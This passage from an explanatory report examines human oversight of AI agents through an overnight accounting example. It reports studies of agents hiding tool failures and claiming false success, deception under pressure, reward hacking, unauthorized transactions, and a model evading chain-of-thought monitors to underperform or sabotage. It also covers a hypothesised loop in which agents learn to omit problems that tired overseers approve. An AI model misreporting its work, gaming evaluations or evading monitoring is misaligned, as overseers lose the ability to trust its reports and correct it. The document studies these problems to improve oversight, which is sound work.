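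Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions were also collected, and were more informative. The ratings averaged 4.14 for defects participants fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But the ratings were useful only for comparing one person's checks with each other, since people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than people who rated themselves low. Participants gave the ratings after the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

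Activity was an even less reliable guide. Participants who fixed a defect did not type faster or move the cursor farther than those who missed it. They spent longer on the task, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8, and went without typing for 62% of that time, compared with 43%. They may have been reading the requirements or thinking about what could go wrong. However, finding and fixing a defect takes time, so some of the extra minutes may be a result of catching the error rather than the reason for it. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish the two groups, and eye movements did not do so reliably. Software that counts clicks and keystrokes could give a low score to someone who has stopped typing to think about possible errors.

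People can get better at catching errors without checking more often. Participants made extra checks in about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks seem to have been relevant, and they interpreted the results better, although only the improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant. One participant, who had been sure of all three first-round solutions and then learned that one was wrong, began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Overseers at work are seldom told what they missed. Practice with the study's tools may also explain some of the improvement.

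Skill in Python seems to matter too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The percentages are rough, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they fit Mitchell and colleagues' argument that overseers need to know the task. Less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident.

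### What a visible failure does to the next check

If a visible failure prompts people to start checking, it might also make them more careful with the next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people look harder and that a single success may be enough to undo this, which would be an unusually quick return of complacency.

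The researchers call this result suggestive, mainly because the 11 cases came from just six people. Nearly all of them contributed two cases each, so a couple of careless participants could account for much of the difference. Different tasks also came at different points in the sequence. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but that adjustment cannot make up for having so few people.

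Another reason for caution is that participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, they should have fixed about four of the 11, but they fixed one. Either a success after a failure makes people less careful than they were to begin with, or chance made the drop look larger than it was. Overall, participants fixed roughly four in ten silent defects both before and after a visible failure.

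### How far the numbers apply

The tasks were short, and each involved a single function. Real projects are larger, so a reviewer has more places to miss an error, but developers also know their own projects and may care more about the outcome. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the work had been serious.

The researchers also chose the defects, picking ones that would pass the automatic checks. With different defects, the overall figure of 39% could have been much higher or lower, as the gap between billing and room bookings suggests. The agent produced faulty code in four of the six tasks, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent is nearly always right, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

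For these reasons, 39% is a poor estimate of how many silent errors developers catch at work. The order of the steps is more likely to hold elsewhere. Anyone relying on a test has to think of the right risk, test for it, understand the result and correct the error, and can fail at any step. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) mentions a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer, in which the choice of method had more effect on how often people encountered a problematic action than on whether they could correct it.

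### Judging the agent's own tests

Having the AI write assertions can make reviewing easier. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result doesn't meet a condition it must satisfy. A developer can then review a short condition instead of the whole program. This works only if developers can tell a correct assertion from an incorrect one.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) had 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, judge ten assertions each. On average, the programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was correct or not, and whether they judged it correctly or not.

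Participants rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent, but they leaned towards accepting. They did worst on an incorrect assertion about a function that was supposed to list the numbers two lists had in common, without repeats. The assertion looked plausible but failed when the first list contained the same number twice. Only 10% of participants rejected it, while 92% accepted the correct assertion for the same function.

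Participants also took less time to accept an incorrect assertion (97 seconds on average) than to spot the mistake (123 seconds). In a follow-up, ten programmers described their thinking aloud. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through an example that broke it, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. People who look for a counterexample only once they are suspicious will tend to accept mistakes that look reasonable. Many participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment likewise never looked for an example that would break the code.

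Kaufman and colleagues expected a written explanation beside the assertion to improve accuracy, but it did not. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required made people less accurate than complete explanations did. They also made people more confident than no explanation did (4.25 compared with 3.99 out of 5).

The assertions and explanations came from models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes and perhaps different ones. The functions were also short enough to fit in a survey. More experienced programmers did no better, unlike in *Looks Fine to Me*. That may be because judging a logical statement is an unfamiliar task even for good programmers, but neither study was designed to test this.

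### Checking the easy part

People also tend to check whatever is easiest to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people at a large technology company as they worked with a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had failed to find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the mistake, because the agent could add correctly using an estimated price.

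In a later experiment with 12 other participants, nine checked the agent's calculations. People often verified parts like these, where they could be sure of the answer, and missed errors elsewhere. The researchers also tried a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.82 on a seven-point scale with the new display and 3.64 with the old one. These figures are imprecise because there were so few participants, but they are a reason not to judge a display by how confident its users feel.

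### Checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of this practice. In the research it describes, nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the rest, the second nurse already knew the first nurse's conclusion, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

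Both kinds of check look the same in the records. Zhao and colleagues point out that researchers often count a check as done because someone recorded it, which makes it hard to say how well double-checking works. The evidence on whether it reduces errors is mixed, though at least one rigorous study found a significant reduction. A junior nurse may also suspect an error but not correct it, out of reluctance to question a senior colleague's work.

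A person can also look directly at a problem without noticing it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched chest scans for small lumps. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average lump, into the last scan. Twenty did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. The radiologists were doing the job they had been given, and missing a gorilla would not harm a patient, but an overseer searching for one kind of error could miss another in the same way. Radiologists who spot one abnormality can also become less likely to notice others in the same image, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*.

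Checking can still help. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that people who verify more, for example by looking up a drug in a reference work, tend to follow fewer wrong recommendations, although some still follow them after opening information that shows the system is wrong. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

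A doctor reading a consultation note drafted by software can compare it with what she remembers, whereas an accounts clerk checking a night's postings has no such memory to draw on. Even so, omissions are hard for the doctor to spot. She can see a wrong dose on the page and question it, but if the software has left out an allergy, she has to remember that the patient mentioned one.

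## How the agent's own reports shape what the overseer knows

The accounts clerk was asleep while the agent worked, so nearly everything she knows about the night comes from the agent: the plan it wrote beforehand, any questions it asked, its closing summary and the reasons it gave. She uses these much as a pilot uses instruments, but a pilot's altimeter works independently of the autopilot. The students in Skitka's flight simulation also had separate gauges to check the automated aid against, but the clerk has no separate record to check unless she opens the bank's file.

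Her summary can be wrong even if the agent concealed nothing. On the night the agent misread the refunds, its check repeated the misreading, so it reported that every account was reconciled. The same mistake affected both the balances and the report, so reading the report more carefully would not have revealed it.

### Four faults in a report

Suppose the bank's file will not open one night, so the agent uses the previous day's copy and doesn't mention this in its summary. That is an omission, even though every sentence in the summary might be true. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which sets out a procedure for auditing coding agents, describes a common form of omission in which the agent's tools return errors or timeouts, but the agent leaves them out of its summary and reports success.

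False success means reporting a failed step as done. For example, the agent tries to post 12 corrections, the ledger rejects them, and the agent lists them as posted in its summary. The auditing procedure also counts it as false success when an agent claims to have run a test that it never ran, or reports "all endpoints working" after one had failed. An auditor starts by collecting everything the agent told the user about what it did, what works and what it verified. The clerk could do a small version of this audit by checking the ledger for the 12 corrections.

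Comparing the summary with the log does not reveal unwarranted confidence. If the bank starts using a new code and the agent guesses that it means a refund, both the log and the summary will show refunds, and neither will show that the agent guessed. Calibration, the match between how sure a system sounds and how often it is right, can be poor even in very capable models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos 5.2 model with expert teams and found that it overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

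Finally, the agent's stated reasons may not match what drove the action. The agent might say it credited a £60 payment to a customer because the reference numbers agreed, when it had picked the first customer who owed £60. If the reference numbers do agree, the clerk could check the explanation and find nothing wrong. She would expect the agent to stop when a payment has no reference number, but it would keep matching by amount. To find out what the agent relies on, someone would have to remove the reference number and see whether the match changes. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that models' written reasoning does not always reflect what drove their actions.

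### Agents that hid their failures

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the first two faults directly in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* They borrowed the idea of upward deception from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. They define it as a case where someone who reads only the agent's final report would conclude that the task succeeded, while someone who reads the full record of the agent's actions would conclude that it failed. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

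The researchers wrote 200 tasks in areas such as medicine, law and economics, each with an ordinary obstacle. They removed any wording that pressed agents to succeed or warned them against making things up, then gave the tasks to agents built on 11 models and had GPT-5 judge the answers.

| Obstacle | What the researchers counted | Average of 11 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 62.5% |
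| The file did not contain the answer | Answered without saying so | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| The file was unreadable, but one with a similar name was not | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading a file | Did not report that the download failed | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| The file to download did not exist | Did not report that the download failed | 60.7% | 0% |

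When the file did not exist, agents invented one, saved it under the requested name and passed it off as genuine in 45% of cases on average. GPT-5 often wrote a file too but labelled the contents as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest. They think OpenAI's work on reducing deception in GPT-5 probably explains this. If so, the training did not carry over to the case of the broken reading tool, where GPT-5 hid the failure as often as the average model.

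The logs often contained the truth, in some cases with a line such as "Dose found: None" just before a confident answer. An overseer who read the log would have caught the problem at once, but the answer alone gave a specific figure with a plausible explanation.

The way the researchers set the tasks explains part of this result. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left little room to report a broken tool. When the researchers dropped this requirement for three models, the share of hidden failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek's model, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. An accounts summary that offers only "reconciled" or "not reconciled" might hide failures in the same way. Telling these three models not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but between 25% and 50% of failures still went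 unreported.

DeepSeek's model was also more likely to leave the failed download unreported when another task followed (90% of cases) than when the download was the whole task (70%). The difference was smaller for the other two models. An overnight run is a long chain of tasks, and its summary tends to focus on the last one.

"Deception" may be too strong a word for some of these false reports. Guo and colleagues suggest that training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and that a failed tool often appears to the agent as one short line of text, which it treats as a minor problem. A false summary misleads a clerk whatever its cause, but the cause affects the remedy. Clearer error messages could help an agent that overlooks its failures, but would do little about one that has learned to hide them.

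### What newer models do

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones on 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same facts, files and tools, but one added an inducement to misreport. This could be pressure (a missed deadline may mean replacement), an incentive (such as a better ranking), an opportunity (someone checks only that the attachments are complete) or a conflict between goals. The agents had been given the relevant facts, so the researchers could tell a misleading report from ignorance. The table gives the share of runs they classed as deceptive for four of the models.

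| Model | Tool use, neutral | Tool use, induced | Long tasks, neutral | Long tasks, induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% | 36.8% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 36.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% | 54.8% | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19.1% | 78.4% | 50.5% | 98.5% |

In the long tasks, new facts arrived as the agent worked, and it had to correct what it had recorded earlier. Of the three task types, this is the closest to an overnight run. A firm that tested Grok 4.5 only under neutral conditions would conclude that the model's reports were among the most reliable, and would be badly wrong as soon as someone gave the model a reason to slant them.

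Some of the inducements came close to asking for a misleading report. In one example, an agent had to assess a claim while the department wanted to keep the original conclusion without reopening the review. An agent that goes along with this may be doing what its user wants while misleading a later reader. The rates measured with inducements are therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent misleads an overseer who wants the truth. But workplaces do contain such hints, and managers can give them unintentionally, for example by writing that every account must be reconciled by six.

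Xu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 misreported less often when given more inducements to do so. It misreported in 58.7% of runs with an incentive alone, but in 19.3% when they added pressure, conflict and opportunity. Explicit refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The added inducements may have made the request look like the kind of manipulation that models learn to refuse. They tested this with only one model and one order of inducements.

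Induced deception was least common in software engineering (37.2%) and almost twice as common in finance and organisational management (72.7%). Xu and colleagues think this may be because tests can expose a false claim about code, while checking a financial claim can mean piecing together evidence from many steps. The software tasks also differed in kind from the others, so ease of checking may not fully explain the gap. Claude Fable 5 judged all the runs, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 100.

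Developers' own tests show large improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to elicit false claims from a model about completed actions, access to tools, checks it had made or work still running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a second test, similar to Guo and colleagues' test with a broken reading tool, the models had to answer a question without a working search tool. Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. These ratios don't show how often Astra still misreports its work, since a fourfold drop could be from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%.

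Anthropic also reports progress. In its test, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's (2026) analysis of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This is hard to reconcile with the 58.3% that Xu and colleagues found for Claude Opus 5 in long tasks with no inducement, but the two tests used different models, tasks and definitions. Low rates in a developer's coding test do not establish that its agents will report honestly on other work, such as overnight bookkeeping.

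Independent measurements also vary widely between developers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI testing company, on reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the assigned task. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026 according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reward hacking differs from false reporting because an agent could cheat and then admit it, but if the agent doesn't admit it, an overseer who sees only the score is misled.

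### Signs of accuracy that mislead

The clues people use to judge whether a colleague's report is right can fail when the report comes from an AI agent. A colleague who writes fluently about the refunds has usually understood them, but a language model can write just as fluently about a step that failed. If right and wrong summaries read equally well, the clerk can't tell them apart by the quality of the writing. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users nevertheless took ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy.

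They cite similar findings about references. A reference can help by telling the reader where to check. If the agent put the line number from the bank's file beside every posting, anyone who looked up the right line would see that it was a refund. But the numbers also make the summary look well supported to a clerk who checks none of them.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is a subtler problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which sycophantic models endorsed users' behaviour more often than human judges did in the same situations, and users preferred and trusted these models more than less sycophantic ones. They also describe work by Sharma and colleagues on real conversations with Claude. In some of these, users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality, yet the users rated the conversations favourably.

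These findings come from ordinary conversations, not from people overseeing agents. But overseers do question their agents, as participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did when they asked theirs to "check" its own work. If the clerk asks whether the refunds look all right, a sycophantic agent can easily say yes. She would learn more by asking for a list of every refund that increased what a customer owed, because she can compare the list with the bank's file.

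### What developers ask of their agents

Anthropic has published a constitution, and OpenAI a Model Spec, describing how their models should behave. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists several properties that Anthropic assesses when checking whether a model keeps to the constitution. They include truthfulness (asserting only what the model believes to be true), calibration (expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low) and non-deception (not creating false impressions, for instance through framing).

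These properties cover three of the four faults fairly well. A truthful agent would not report a rejected posting as done, a calibrated one would say it had guessed what a code meant, and a non-deceptive one would disclose it had used yesterday's file. Mismatched reasons are harder to rule out, because a model could sincerely give a wrong explanation of its own behaviour.

OpenAI teaches its models the Model Spec by having them work through many examples of how its principles apply in real situations. OpenAI says it pays special attention to deception of users because a model that misrepresents its work makes that work harder to supervise, and may also tend to put finishing a task ahead of safety. Training also penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they come up.

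Agents should also ask for the user's approval before certain actions. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy that lists when they must do so, such as before some purchases and messages. In workplace tests designed to cause trouble, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases without the policy and 7.4% with it. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 6.8% and 4.3%. In the remaining cases the agent never asked the user, so a lack of requests is weak evidence that nothing needed her approval.

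The evidence that models comply is also mixed for Astra, which misreports its work less than Sol but has a chain of thought that is harder to monitor. OpenAI inspects a model's work by monitoring this chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts or answers. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being noticed. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it has found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning.

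A model may also behave better in a test because it recognises the test. OpenAI found cases in which models reasoned about how they would be graded or monitored, and it lists this awareness as one reason for caution about its results. The best evidence of compliance would therefore come from comparing agents' claims with the records of their ordinary work. OpenAI came closer to this by simulating Astra on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but the flags covered all kinds of serious misbehaviour, so they do not measure honest reporting separately. Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

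### When approval becomes the target

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseers could also influence the agent's reports. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and often evaluate deployed agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users object. An alert overseer may question a plan and withhold approval, but one who is tired or has lost the skill to judge it may approve anything that reads well. If the developer counts approvals from both as successes, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Overseers then have less reason to look closely, and their approvals become even less informative.

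A made-up example shows when this would happen. Suppose the agent can write a candid summary that lists three refunds it was unsure about, or a smooth one that leaves them out. When the clerk is alert, she approves 80% of the candid summaries and only 40% of the smooth ones, because she notices that something is missing. When she is tired, she approves 60% of the candid ones, since the doubts they list mean more work for her, and all of the smooth ones. If she is tired half the time, she approves 70% of each kind. If she is tired more than half the time, training on her approvals rewards the agent for leaving the refunds out. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the developer measures approval and the work approved most often isn't the best work.

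Parts of this argument have good support. People prefer agreeable models, so training on their preferences probably rewards agreeableness. People also approve many things without noticing what is wrong, as Anthropic found when most of its paid testers let a dangerous command through. Agents also conceal failures, although Guo and colleagues' experiment does not show that they learned to do so from tired users. The agents in that experiment had no information about who would read their reports or how carefully.

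The rest is conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and describe no agent whose reports became smoother because its overseers were worn out. They also worry that an agent might predict what a particular overseer will not inspect and keep its problems there. This is more speculative, because the agent would have to detect signs of inattention and act on them, whereas the training loop needs only many careless approvals.

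The loop may be weak, for two reasons. OpenAI's results for false claims moved in the opposite direction from what the loop would produce, presumably because developers can penalise misreporting directly when they can check reports against the record. Developers also increasingly use feedback from AI systems instead of human ratings. Mitchell and colleagues regard this as a further loss, because human feedback then does less to correct the model. They may be right, but a tired clerk's approvals would then also do less damage.

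One proposed test is to track whether an agent's style changes as its user shows more signs of fatigue, for example by becoming more confident or easier to skim. A correlation would not show that the agent is responding to the fatigue itself, because tired people may ask for shorter summaries, and the work late in a session may differ from the work at the start. A more convincing test would be to have the same agent report the same finished work, once after a history of careful questions and once after a history of instant approvals, and count how many of the known problems appear in each summary.

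A firm could cause something similar without any training. If it tries two agents for a month and keeps the one whose summaries its staff approve faster, it may be choosing the agent that leaves more out.

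## How an unnoticed error spreads

Once the clerk approves a summary that doesn't show the misread refunds, other people and programs start using the wrong balances. This is error propagation, in which one error causes further errors in later steps, other agents, records or people's decisions.

When one of an agent's mistakes causes nine others, correcting the first doesn't correct the rest. All ten have to be put right, just as if they were unrelated. If the clerk fixes the refund, for example, the customer has still received the reminder.

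### Four routes

An agent's later steps can build on an earlier mistake. For example, an agent might raise a customer's balance when it should have lowered it, conclude that the customer is over the credit limit and hold back the next order. Both later steps are correct given the balance, so checking them alone would not reveal the error. Mitchell and colleagues describe tool hallucination as one way such chains begin. A model may invent a tool, run a real one with the wrong settings or misreport its output, and the rest of the plan then depends on the result. They cite research that found efforts to improve models' reasoning made tool hallucination worse.

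An error can also stay in a shared file or in the agent's memory until something reuses it. Many agents keep notes between runs. If this one writes down that the bank's refund code means a charge, it will make the same mistake the next night, and so will any other agent that reads the notes. If the clerk corrects every balance but not the notes, the balances could be wrong again the next morning.

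Copies of one model can repeat the same mistake. If the firm runs the same agent at five branches, all five may misread the code. These errors have a common cause and don't spread from branch to branch, but their effect on an overseer is similar because five matching results look like confirmation. A firm that asks a second copy of the model to check the first has the same problem.

Finally, people may treat the output as a source. The sales manager puts the inflated figure in a board paper, and an analyst quotes it. A month later, someone asks an agent to verify the figure, and the agent finds two documents that agree. This can happen without anyone being careless, because it is usually reasonable to rely on a board paper.

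### How many errors escape

Suppose the overnight agent takes 200 steps (n), each with a 0.5% chance (p) of a consequential error. On average it makes n × p = 1 error a night. The chance of a night with no errors is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%.

The clerk reviews a share r of the steps and catches a share d, the detection rate, of the errors in them. The average number of errors that escape per night is n × p × (1 − r × d). If she reviews every step (r = 1) and catches 40% of the errors, an average of 0.6 errors escape per night, and at least one escapes on about 45% of nights. That detection rate is close to the share of silent defects that participants fixed in *Looks Fine to Me*.

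She would let through the same 0.6 errors if she reviewed a random half of the steps but caught 80% of the errors in them. A firm may therefore gain nothing by requiring its staff to review every step if they review each one half as carefully. She could let through fewer errors by choosing the steps most likely to go wrong.

The number of wrong items depends on how far each error spreads before someone finds it. Detection delay (T) is the time, or the number of work cycles, between an error and its discovery. If each wrong item causes b new ones in the next cycle, one error becomes 1 + b + b² + … + bᵀ wrong items after T cycles.

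| New errors caused by each wrong item (b) | Wrong items after two cycles | After five cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 63 |

When b is below 1, the spread dies out. When b is 0.5, the total number of wrong items never passes two, however long the error goes unnoticed. When b is 2, finding the error after two cycles instead of five avoids 56 wrong items. The formula also assumes that each wrong item causes new errors only once. If each wrong balance produced two more every night, the total would triple nightly and reach 243 after five nights.

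Together, the two formulas help a firm decide what to improve. With b = 2, a detection rate of 40% and a delay of five cycles, a night's work leads to an average of 0.6 × 63 = 37.8 wrong items. Doubling the detection rate to 80% cuts the average to 12.6, while keeping the rate at 40% but finding the escaped errors after two cycles cuts it to 4.2. With b = 0.5, better checking helps more, lowering the average from 1.18 to 0.39, while faster discovery lowers it only to 1.05. So speed of discovery matters most for work that feeds a lot of other work.

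The firm would have trouble measuring b, though. Some wrong items also do more harm than others, since a mistaken payment to a supplier may be hard to recover, while a mistaken reminder is just embarrassing. The growth must also stop eventually, because a firm has a limited number of accounts.

### When errors are not independent

The formulas assume that errors are independent, that the agent's error rate stays constant and that nothing corrects an error before the overseer finds it. None of these assumptions is safe with an AI agent.

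Suppose that on one night in 200 the bank changes a code and the agent gets all 200 steps wrong, while on every other night it makes no errors. The average is still one error a night, but the clerk will now probably catch all 200 errors if she recognises the misread code, and miss them all if she doesn't. The average of 0.6 escaped errors is therefore a poor guide to how many will escape after a code change.

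The error rate can also rise during a run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best of this group, a Qwen model, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be about 4.5% a turn to produce that result, far above the rate on the first turn.

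To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers were wrong. They then measured how often the model updated the total correctly at turn 100, without penalizing it for starting from a wrong total. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model made a new one. Longer records also lowered accuracy by themselves. Very large models largely overcame the effect of length, but not that of their own past errors.

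Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It may happen because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely. If the accounts agent's error rate rose from 0.5% to 2% after its first mistake, the chance of at least one error in a night would still be 63%, but the average number of errors would rise from 1 to 2.1.

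Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This is good news, since developers now commonly build agents on such models. But the models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may explain the result. An accounts agent has to use earlier balances because each night's work starts from the previous night's, so it can still carry a wrong figure forward even if past errors don't make it more likely to make new ones.

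Deleting the earlier record helped models without this kind of reasoning, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in agents on tests more realistic than the artificial running-total task, including one that simulates online shopping.

### One error in a team of agents

Firms often divide work among several agents, partly hoping the agents will catch each other's mistakes. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building such teams. In each, they planted one error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's instructions. They then counted how many agents repeated the error or relied on it, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it.

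In five of the six frameworks, the error eventually reached every agent, even in some teams that had an agent assigned to review the work. In frameworks that passed messages down a chain, the error spread one agent at a time, while in those with a supervising agent it spread to all the workers once the supervisor had adopted it. In two frameworks with a supervisor, errors planted with the supervisor reached 100% of agents, but errors planted with a worker reached only 9.7% in one and 15.9% in the other.

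Xie and colleagues' mathematical model has a threshold much like b = 1. It depends on the chance that an agent picks up the error from another whose messages it reads (β), how densely the agents are connected (ρ) and the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round (δ). The error grows at first if β × ρ is greater than δ. For example, if every agent reads messages from two others (ρ = 2) and β is 0.4, the error spreads unless agents have at least an 80% chance of dropping it in each round. When the researchers fitted the model to their results, δ was between 0 and 0.025, so agents that had adopted the error hardly ever dropped it.

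Errors that were corrected later had also spread further. When the researchers stepped in at the second step of a project, the agents had produced 1.0 rounds of work containing the error, compared with 2.9 at the fourth step and 3.9 at the sixth. This growth is steady and much slower than the doubling in the example with b = 2. However, the measure is bound to rise with time, and it doesn't show how hard the work was to fix.

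The planted error was also more likely to spread because it was in the agents' instructions, which they are supposed to follow. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final result in less than 12% of runs in most combinations of framework and task, although in one combination it did so in 47%. A wrong rule in an agent's standing instructions is therefore probably much more dangerous than a wrong remark from another agent. The note about the bank's refund code could be either, depending on whether the agent treats its notes as rules.

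### How much a team's structure matters

Cemri and colleagues (2025) identified 14 ways that teams of agents fail, in three groups: badly specified work, agents that misunderstand or fail to inform each other, and inadequate checking. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) builds on this classification and compares a single agent with four kinds of team. The study covered 260 combinations of model, structure and test, with tasks in web research, financial analysis, planning, office work, software repair and command-line use. Every combination had the same tools and a matched computing budget, so a team could not do better merely by doing more work.

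| Structure | How the agents work | Error amplification in the record of work | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work alone and a program joins their results | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate each other's results | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs agents that also talk to each other | 5.1 | 45.2% |
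| Centralised | A coordinator directs agents and checks their results | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The amplification factor of 17.2 estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce. It does not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as many tasks, which would be impossible because a single agent already fails 53% of them. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times as many as a single agent. Kim and colleagues put the amplification of failures at roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

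*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a limit on how much a team can amplify failures. If n agents each do a separate part of a job and nobody checks them, the job fails at most n times as often as one agent would. A coordinator that catches a share d of the errors lowers the risk. Like the escape formula, this model assumes that errors are independent and d is stable. The paper compares its result with Kim and colleagues' factors of 17.2 and 4.4, but those factors measure something different, so they only weakly support the formula.

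The structure of the work mattered more than these averages suggest. In financial analysis, where agents could look into revenue, costs and regulation separately, centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent. In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Nightly reconciliation has some features of both tasks, since one customer's account rarely depends on another's, but tonight's balances depend on last night's.

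After Kim and colleagues controlled for differences such as efficiency, error amplification no longer predicted team performance. Their results are good evidence that uncoordinated teams waste effort and solve fewer tasks, but weaker evidence that spreading errors are the reason. The newest models in the comparison, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were from 2025.

### Mistakes that agents repair

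Agents correct some errors before anyone sees them. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams in which agents checked each other's work, or a coordinator checked it, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer on financial analysis, where numbers made checking easier. Coordinators helped most with forgotten information. Agents in teams with a coordinator lost track of something established earlier in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Teams of independent agents, which could not check each other, made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent.

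If the accounts agents repaired 22.7% of their errors and the clerk then caught 40% of the rest, the average number that escaped each night would fall from 0.6 to about 0.46. That reduction would be useful, but it assumes that the clerk is just as good at catching the errors the agents missed, and those may well be the ones she would also miss. The checks also use resources, and centralised teams ended up solving about as many tasks as a single agent.

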